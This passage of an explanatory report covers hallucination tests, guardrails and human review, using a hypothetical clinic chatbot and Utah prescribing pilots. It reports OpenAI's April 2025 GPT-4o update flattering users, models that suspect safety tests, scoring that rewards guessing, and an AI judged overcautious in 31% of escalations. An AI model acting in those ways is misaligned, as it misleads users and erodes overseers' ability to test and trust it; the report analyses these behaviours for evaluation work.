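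Teams also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, particularly when later work depends on it. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, so their number grew even though their share of pull requests fell. None of these measures would detect an unexploited security hole or tangled code that is hard to change. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out slower damage.

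Other studies of programmers also give mixed evidence about how much people check AI output. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers surveyed reported checking whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found from open-source project records that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little previous stake in the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The two studies cover different people and different kinds of checking, so they don't contradict each other, but a manager who relied only on the survey could easily overestimate how much code people read.

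He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go in without a human reviewer. A company could also have an experienced engineer re-examine a random sample of silently approved changes each month to estimate how many faults went unnoticed, since the revert rate doesn't count them.

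## Evaluation protocols and what model tests leave out

Re-examining a sample of approved changes finds faults after they have reached the shared code. Testing before launch could find some of these faults sooner if the test resembles how people will use the system.

### Model, product and setting

An AI company can ask a model thousands of questions before releasing it. The software firm that built the skin clinic's chatbot can test the finished bot with its instructions, filters and access to the staff page. The clinic can then see what visitors and receptionists do with the answers.

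| Test of | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often does it invent a qualification when it doesn't know? | Whether the bot will give it the staff page |
| The product | Does the bot describe each member of staff correctly? | What visitors make of its answers |
| The product in its setting | Do visitors choose a suitable doctor, and does anyone notice the bot's mistakes? | Whether another clinic would get the same result |

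Good results at one level often don't carry over to the next. In the Oxford experiment with medical descriptions, models working alone named relevant conditions far more often than people using them did. Penda's clinics got very different results from the same underlying model before and after managers coached staff to use it. A product can also do better than its model, because a model that can't describe Dr Lindqvist correctly on its own may do so once it has the staff page.

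Tests in the setting where a model is used come closest to measuring harm, but they are slow and expensive. By the time a clinic has followed a few hundred visitors, the AI company may have replaced the model. Model tests are cheap to repeat and make it easy to compare models. A deployer can therefore use published model tests to draw up a shortlist and focus its own effort on the questions only it can answer.

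### The parts of a protocol

A written protocol stops people from deciding what counts as success after they have seen the results. For the clinic's bot, it would have six parts:

- *intended use*: the bot answers questions about staff, prices and appointments, and sends questions about symptoms to the front desk;
- *representative cases*: questions from the clinic's real emails and phone calls, including vague and misspelt ones;
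- *error costs*: how much worse a false qualification is than a wrong price, and how much a needless refusal costs;
- *pass mark*: for example, no false qualifications and at most three wrong prices in 300 answers;
- *independent grader*: somebody who knows the right answers and gains nothing from a pass;
- *retesting*: a fresh run after every change to the model, the instructions or the documents.

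The harm that each error could cause affects most other parts of an evaluation protocol. Suppose one bot gets three answers about parking wrong and another invents a single qualification. The second bot would score better on a simple count of errors, even though it is more dangerous.

The choice of grader matters because people who want a product to succeed tend to read doubtful answers generously. Penda's own audit found no unsafe advice from a version of its tool that later reviewers faulted. The clinic's practice manager knows the staff's qualifications but is not an ideal grader, having chosen the bot and promised to launch it by Monday. A colleague could mark the answers about qualifications in an hour.

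### What 300 clean answers show

A bot that passes all 300 questions may still make mistakes, because a rare error may not have come up. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians don't rule out a rate unless it would give so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still in play therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

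because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean answers, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000. The bot may be far better than that, but 300 questions can't show it. The fifty questions suggested earlier for the clinic would leave room for a rate of about 6%, and ruling out more than one error in 10,000 answers would take 30,000 clean tests.

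The rule assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the real ones. If the bot goes wrong only when visitors misspell "Lindqvist", a manager who types 300 correctly spelled questions will not find the fault. The rule also assumes that the software firm has not adjusted the bot to fit the test questions. If the bot fails two questions and the firm adds an instruction to correct them, a clean second run on the same 300 shows that those two errors are gone, but not that the error rate is below 1%.

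Only a large organisation, such as a model developer, can run 30,000 tests with known answers, but its questions won't cover the clinic's staff. The clinic can get more out of a small test by devoting most of its questions to staff qualifications, where an error would do the most damage.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how readily they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another model sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination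 rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a November 2026 rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

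Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra. Astra's accuracy lies between Opus's, which works out at about 65%, and Fable's, which was 79%. Astra therefore gave wrong answers to between about 12% and 21% of all the questions, so the first figure does not mean that it gets most questions wrong. The questions were very hard and had to be answered without a search engine, and a product that looks things up could do much better.

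The denominator also makes comparisons awkward, because every extra fact a model learns removes a question from its denominator and leaves the harder ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, gives Fable a net score of 67, meaning it had 67 more correct answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. It got about 12 per 100 wrong, which works out to a hallucination rate of about 57%. Fable has the best net score, but it guesses almost as readily as Astra on questions it can't answer, though there are fewer of them.

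Still, the difference between 59% and 4% is too large to explain away. No deployer took part in these tests, so the difference must come mainly from how the developers built and configured their models. This is some of the best evidence that developers influence how often false answers reach the public. Deployers also have some influence because they choose the model and its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, for example, was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

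Rates also change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier set of questions, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current set, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor. A new version can also score better overall but worse on something that matters to a particular deployer. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis's general index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. A firm that used the older model to explain its code to new staff could have upgraded because of the higher index score and got worse explanations.

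### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential AI tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

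Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, along with the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. One that is 90% sure would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. Under right-or-wrong scoring the penalty is zero, and even a 1% chance of being right is worth taking.

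Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. A clinic would probably want a higher threshold for questions about qualifications. The table applies four penalties to the autumn results. Astra is missing because the published summary doesn't give its exact accuracy.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
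|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The last two columns are rough because they come from rounded figures, and the top three models are effectively tied at a penalty of 3. But Argon moves from last place when wrong answers carry no penalty to first when the penalty is nine points. Google's newer model, Carbon, gives about ten more correct answers per 100 than Argon and about two and a half more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better of the two unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good, and only the deployer is likely to know whether it does.

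The table rescores answers that the models gave under one set of instructions. If those instructions had mentioned a nine-point penalty, the models might have abstained more often. Whether that would have helped depends on how well they can distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that older models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Penalties can also reward models that give no useful answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025. A test with a heavy penalty therefore also needs a minimum number of correct answers.

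Developers respond to the rankings that customers use, so the people who design tests share some responsibility for models' guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar point when it launched its test, though it accepted that failed attempts can be useful in tasks such as programming. It now includes the test among the nine in its general index, which gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing, and want the mainstream tests to change their scoring.

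### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are a finished product, so testing them means testing the search and the links as well as the model. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran such a test at the request of the *New York Times* (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). An automated browser searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions with known answers. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview gave the right answer, and its own HallOumi++ model to check whether the linked passages supported every claim.

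Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess, about 91% gave the right answer. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by their links. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one claim that the linked passages did not support. An unsupported claim may well be true, but a reader cannot confirm it by following the link.

On 158 questions for which Oumi had results from both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, wrong answers fell from 11% with the older model to 6% with the newer one, but answers that were both correct and fully supported also fell, from 52% to 38%. A test of accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement.

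The 91% is the more reliable of the two main figures because the judge could compare each overview with a known answer. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches, and said it preferred its own corrected version. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. This answers the complaint about errors but not the one about real searches. Few people ask Google questions as obscure as SimpleQA's, so the 9% does not estimate how often ordinary searches produce a false summary.

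The figure for support is less certain. Oumi kept only the overviews whose links all pointed to exact passages it could find, a little over a third of the 4,326 searches mentioned in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Gemini may also have used other text on the same pages, so some claims may have had support that Oumi did not count. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be up to about 12%. Oumi also promotes its checking technology in the same article. The problem remains despite these limitations, but a second group with a different judge could easily get a figure quite different from 39%.

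SimpleQA's questions have answers that should not change over time, so the test leaves out recent news. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview read that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* article that contradicted it. To learn how often this happens, Google would have to test the overviews on news from the day of the test.

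### Scores and real work

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its name suggests. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance. In 27%, the designers chose questions at least partly because those were easy to obtain.

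Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still fail at sums with larger numbers. The clinic could make the same mistake by taking all its test questions from the "frequently asked questions" page, where every question already has a tidy answer.

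Models may also have seen a test's questions during training, which would make its scores less valid. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason and compares results on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores differed by 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the ranking, though the comparison doesn't test whether the questions resemble a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

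A deployer can measure that gap by giving several models tasks from its own past work and grading the results against the standard it expects of employees. General rankings are a poor substitute. In the 2025 test by Jackson and colleagues, the top models in the six subject areas came from three companies, so the best choice for a law firm may not suit a clinic.

Many deployers already have suitable tasks on file and people who know what good work looks like. Those people should do the grading, because models used as judges tend to favour their own output, and the scores a model gives itself will probably be too high.

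### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter its users. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI (2025) explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* how the update got through its tests. (*Sycophancy* here means telling people what they want to hear.)

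The model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users' reactions. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff then talked to the model, as they do before each launch. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

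OpenAI therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a few testers' unease. It relied on the quantitative results, and has since called this the wrong decision. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users was a poor safeguard against that because it measured much the same thing as those ratings. If people enjoy flattery, flattering answers will score well on both. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which fits this pattern.

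This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers expressed their concerns. But the company had little to gain from inventing a warning it had overruled. The users in the trial were also pleased with the model, which weakens the idea that end users will act as the last check.

A protocol could require a targeted test whenever several testers share a doubt. Letting every uneasy tester block a release would be too strict, because testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out well. In this case, staff could have given the old and new versions the same weak business plans and counted how often each praised them. OpenAI said it would treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking future launches, even when user trials look good.

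### Models that suspect a test

GPT-4o's testers saw roughly the behaviour that users later saw, but a model that picks up signs of a test may behave differently after launch. During safety tests, some recent models have written that the situation might be a test.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Testers can check whether suspicion changes its behaviour by comparing the cases in which it raised the possibility with those in which it did not. But if it raised the possibility in 95% of 200 cases, only ten would be left for comparison, and those ten might be unusual in other ways. The model's good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

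A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less for false answers than for agents. A model that has never encountered Dr Lindqvist's qualifications can't reliably state them whether or not it suspects a test, although suspicion could make it more likely to admit that. Testers may also want to know whether an agent will stay within its task when nobody seems to be watching, which is hard to test if the agent suspects that somebody is.

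More realistic tests would help, and deployers have the best material for them. The clinic could run last month's questions, with names and medical details removed, through a new version of its bot. It could also review a sample of live answers each week to see how the bot behaves outside tests.

### Auditing the whole chain

OpenAI's update went wrong because of a combination of changes made inside one company. When several companies supply the parts of a product, there may be no company that can see how the parts combine. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should therefore also study how the parts of an AI supply chain affect one another, from the model to the finished application.

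They give the example of an employer's mental health chatbot. A worker tells it, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the system passes a crisis plan to the language model, which writes a reply suited to someone in crisis. The worker's passing remark about stress leads to a formal report about them. The language model responded appropriately to the information it received, so another part of the system needs repair.

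An audit of the clinic's bot could trace the false credential by replaying the visitor's question and recording what passed between the parts:

- If the staff page was wrong or out of date, the clinic should correct it.
- If the page was right but the search failed to find it, the software firm should repair the search.
- If the model received the right page and still called Dr Lindqvist a dermatologist, the AI company has a fault to look into, and the software firm needs a check on the bot's replies in the meantime.

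This would turn a general argument about responsibility into a factual question about which part failed, though it would not settle who should have noticed the failure.

Full audits would be expensive. A product with five parts, each available in three versions, has 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, and asking 300 questions of each would mean 72,900 tests. Agents are harder still to audit because they can choose tools as they work, so the chain may differ between requests. Companies also have reasons to keep some details private. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and suggest controlled disclosure to auditors instead. Their argument is conceptual and they did not carry out such an audit, so there is no measure yet of how many faults one would find that ordinary product tests miss.

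A small deployer can get part of the benefit without a full audit. For each answer, the software firm could record the model version, the bot's instructions and the documents the search returned. If a visitor complained six weeks later, the three companies could replay the exchange. Without that record, they might have only the visitor's screenshot, and each could plausibly blame the other two.

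## Guardrails and how well they work

A guardrail should stop a false answer before anyone reads or acts on it, while a record of each exchange helps the deployer repair the fault afterwards. The table lists eight kinds of guardrail that the skin clinic's chatbot could have, roughly in the order they would apply to an answer.

| Guardrail | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
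| Limit on topics | Any statement about qualifications, if the topic is barred | A wrong price, if prices are allowed |
| Approved documents | A title invented because the bot had no staff page | A mistake on the staff page |
| Format and rule checks | A price that is not on the price list | A listed price for the wrong treatment |
| Grounding check | "Dermatologist" when the page has "general practitioner" | An answer that matches an outdated page |
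| Abstention threshold | A guess that changes with each attempt | The same wrong answer every time |
| Content classifier | An insult or a threat | A polite falsehood |
| Human approval | A false title that the receptionist recognises | A false title at the end of a long shift |
| Limit on actions | A laser booking that no dermatologist has approved | A routine appointment with the wrong doctor |

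### Topics, documents and rules

Limits on topics are blunt but often reliable, because nobody has to judge whether an answer is true. Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments in Utah, serves only adults, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In another pilot, described by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, and the AI hands over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

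A topic limit does not prevent errors within the permitted topic. Nolla's system could still recommend an acne cream for a rash that isn't acne. A stricter guardrail is also not necessarily safer, because it can block useful answers. If the clinic barred all medical questions, its bot might fail to tell a visitor with a bleeding mole to see a doctor soon. Amer and colleagues argue that withholding permitted information can be dangerous.

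With retrieval, the software searches approved documents and gives the model the relevant passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that this reduces unsupported claims, shows where an answer came from, and makes it safer for the model to decline a question when the documents don't contain the answer.

However, the right passage may never reach the model. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, report such a fault in their own organisation's software. For 221 test questions, the search selected a text containing the answer. The next step trimmed the selected texts to fit the model's input, and in 118 cases (53%) it cut the answer out. After a repair, the answer reached the model in all 221 cases. These counts don't show whether the model then used the passage, but anyone who saw a wrong answer from the faulty version might have blamed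 the model for a fault in the software around it.

Format and rule checks compare an answer with fixed requirements. For example, a rule may require that a price be on the price list, or that the word "dermatologist" appear only beside certain names. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. Nolla's system can select only from preapproved treatments, so it can't invent a drug. But a rule about wording covers only the wording its author thought of, so the dermatologist rule would miss "a specialist in skin disease".

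### Grounding checks and evidence labels

Ozturk and Aydiner want AI systems to label the evidence behind each claim. Their Knowledge Layer Model is a record format, not a language model. A record links each claim to a passage, identifies the passage's version and notes whether the passage supports or contradicts the claim. If the software can't measure something, the record must include the reason instead of a zero. A reviewer could then look up the basis for "board-certified dermatologist" without searching the clinic's whole website.

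These labels depend on the check that assigns them. The simplest check, which scored support by counting the words that a claim and a passage shared, failed badly. On a constructed test set, claims that the evidence contradicted scored 0.89 on average, while claims that it supported scored 0.78. Changing one number or adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its words in place. For example, a staff page stating that Dr Lindqvist "is not a board-certified dermatologist" would contain every word of the bot's false claim.

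The researchers also built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations. On a second constructed set, it caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims (88%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones. On answers from a live system, the version they had chosen in advance as their main test caught 33 of 59 invented answers (56%) and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones (34%). These results did not meet the researchers' own pass mark.

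The two sets differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But a deployer who relied on the 88% figure would have expected far too much. All these results are internal, from researchers whose employer develops the product. This is more reason to be cautious about the good results than the bad ones, which the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

Even a correct label doesn't prove that the model used the passage. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on. If the bot takes Dr Lindqvist's title from its training data and then adds a link to the staff page, updating the page when the title changes won't correct the bot. A deployer can test for this by changing a fact in a trial copy of the source and asking again. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this in five cases and found that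 all five answers followed the changed source, but did not complete the wider experiment.

### Semantic entropy

A grounding check needs a document to compare with the answer. Without one, the software can look for signs that the model is guessing and decline to answer if it finds them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) check whether the answer changes between attempts, as guesses often do. When they repeatedly asked a model, with identical instructions, which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

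Their method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, the measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the clinic's bot answers the question about Dr Lindqvist ten times. Five answers call her a dermatologist, three a general practitioner and two a plastic surgeon. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, however different their wording, and ten different meanings would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The software firm could set a threshold of 0.5 and have the bot refer visitors to the front desk whenever the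 entropy is higher.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors the model repeats consistently. If all ten answers called Dr Lindqvist a dermatologist, the entropy would be 0, and the false answer would reach the visitor. The method also raises false alarms. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. One answer gave only the year, 1998, and two gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

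Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, across 30 combinations of tasks and models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, found less favourable results. The table gives their range across four fairly small models.

| Detector | What it uses | AUC, question answering | AUC, answers from retrieved documents |
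|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Perplexity | The probabilities of the words in one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal signals and labelled examples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 |

Li and colleagues drew five extra answers instead of ten and used different models and a wider range of questions, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Even so, a deployer shouldn't expect 0.79 on its own questions. In this comparison, perplexity did better than semantic entropy while using only a single answer.

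Who can prevent false answers depends partly on who has access to the model's internal signals. SAPLMA needs these signals, which the developer of a closed model has but a software firm renting it normally can't obtain. Some of the most accurate detectors are therefore available only to the developer. Access doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since several other detectors that used internal signals did worse than perplexity.

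Semantic entropy also requires a lot of computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. If no two answers match, the software has to compare all 45 pairs in both directions, which makes 90 comparisons for one question. Long answers need more work because each may contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely (2026)* tests a version that compares each claim with 25 further answers.

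Methods that need less computation may work as well. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) calculate a score from the word probabilities of a single answer. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this score and methods that need several answers. The reduced computation would matter to a bank that answers millions of questions a day, but a small clinic could probably generate the ten answers.

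### Conformal thresholds

All these detectors produce a score, so someone has to set a threshold for what counts as too high. *Conformal* methods set it using held-out cases, which are questions with known answers that weren't used to build the system.

Suppose the clinic wants no more than 2% of visitors' questions to receive a wrong answer. It takes 499 past questions, has the bot answer them all, and records each answer's entropy and whether the answer was wrong. It then sets the threshold as high as it can while keeping

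(wrong answers below the threshold + 1) / (499 + 1) ≤ 0.02

The threshold can therefore let through up to nine wrong answers. The extra 1 allows for the next visitor's question also getting a wrong answer that passes. If that question comes from the same mix as the other 499, it is equally likely to be any one of the 500. At most ten of the 500 can get wrong answers that pass, so the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 10/500, or 2%.

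This works even if the score is a poor guide to accuracy, but the bot will then abstain more often. The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the bot declines. If the bot answers only a fifth of them, a 2% error rate across all questions could mean that 10% of the answers visitors receive are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models (2026)* aims for a stronger guarantee that covers only the answers given. It also notes that a correct answer can take many forms, and that looser definitions of "correct" may admit incomplete or misleading answers.

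The guarantee can fail if new cases differ from the held-out ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust? (2026)* applied a conformal filter to claims from a small model, Qwen3-4B. When the held-out claims came from GPT-4 instead, accuracy could fall below the promised level, especially if that level was high. Some scoring methods still met the promised level, but they kept far fewer correct claims.

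Changing the model's settings can cause the same problem, even if the questions don't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift (2026)* varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the numerical precision at which the computer stores the model. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests under the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under new ones. The clinic's software firm might not know that the AI company had changed the precision to save money. It would need notice of such changes, or it would have to set the threshold again regularly using newly checked answers.

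### False alarms and reviewers' attention

Many ready-made guardrails are content filters and classifiers that look for banned words, threats or hate speech. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, warn that inaccurate medical or financial advice can pass such filters because it sounds plausible. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in persuading companies to do more. Their point still applies to the clinic, because a false medical title contains nothing offensive. When a supplier promises that a product "has guardrails", a buyer should ask which errors they catch and what evidence shows that they do.

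Even a checker designed to find false answers will make mistakes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers a month, 300 of them wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

- 300 × 0.80 = 240 wrong answers flagged
- 9,700 × 0.05 = 485 good answers flagged

Reviewers receive 725 answers, only a third of them wrong, and 60 errors reach users without review. At two minutes per answer, this takes about 24 hours a month, compared with 333 hours to read every answer. If the reviewers correct every error they receive, the share of wrong answers falls from 3% to 0.6%.

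That is a large improvement for 24 hours of work, but it depends on the reviewers' attention. A reviewer who approves every flagged answer without reading it will be right two-thirds of the time, and automation bias makes approval even easier. If reviewers miss 30% of the errors they receive, another 72 get through, for a total of 132.

False alarms take up a larger share of the work as the model improves. The table compares the example with two variations, one in which the model makes a tenth as many errors and one in which the checker performs as Ozturk and Aydiner's detector did on live answers.

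| Case | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Errors missed by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 errors, original checker | 725 | 240 (33%) | 60 |
| 30 errors, original checker | 523 | 24 (5%) | 6 |
| 300 errors, detector with live results | 3,425 | 168 (5%) | 132 |

With the better model, users see fewer errors, but a reviewer has to read about 22 flagged answers to find one error. The weaker detector creates far more work for reviewers, who have to read a third of all answers, and it still misses 132 errors.

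A second checker that relies on the same outdated staff page as the first will miss the same false answers, so adding it may help less than expected. If two checkers with the original accuracy made their mistakes independently, only 12 of the 300 errors would pass both, but reviewers would have to read 1,234 answers a month if either checker could flag an answer. The clinic might do better to keep one checker and send a person only the flagged answers about qualifications and treatment.

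### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Human review can also decrease as evidence accumulates. In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets Nolla's AI issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. A physician approves every prescription before it goes out for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

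If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 prescriptions without an error, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%. Utah therefore stops requiring prior approval while the error rate is still quite uncertain. This is easier to defend for acne creams than for most medicines, because ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second-stage reviews as daily, and a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream after a day without much harm.

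Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions can reveal a persistent fault and protect later patients, but it will not help most people who receive a wrong prescription. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician reads a random 10% of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is about 19% in a single week and about 88% over ten weeks.

Each stage needs a pass mark as well as a number of patients. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. Legion's agreement with Utah explicitly requires that physicians agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, Legion moves to monthly samples.

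Early results from a third company, Doctronic, show why the definition of agreement matters. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. In the other cases, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic also reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But because only disputed cases got a second review, that review could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

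Physicians judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce false alarms but might lead it to approve more renewals wrongly. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with physicians involved in every case. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents in about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

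Doctors outside the company also need a chance to examine the plan. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately, and said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla therefore can't pass all the responsibility to the physicians who review the outputs or to patients who click "I agree".

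### Limits on actions and the limits of filters

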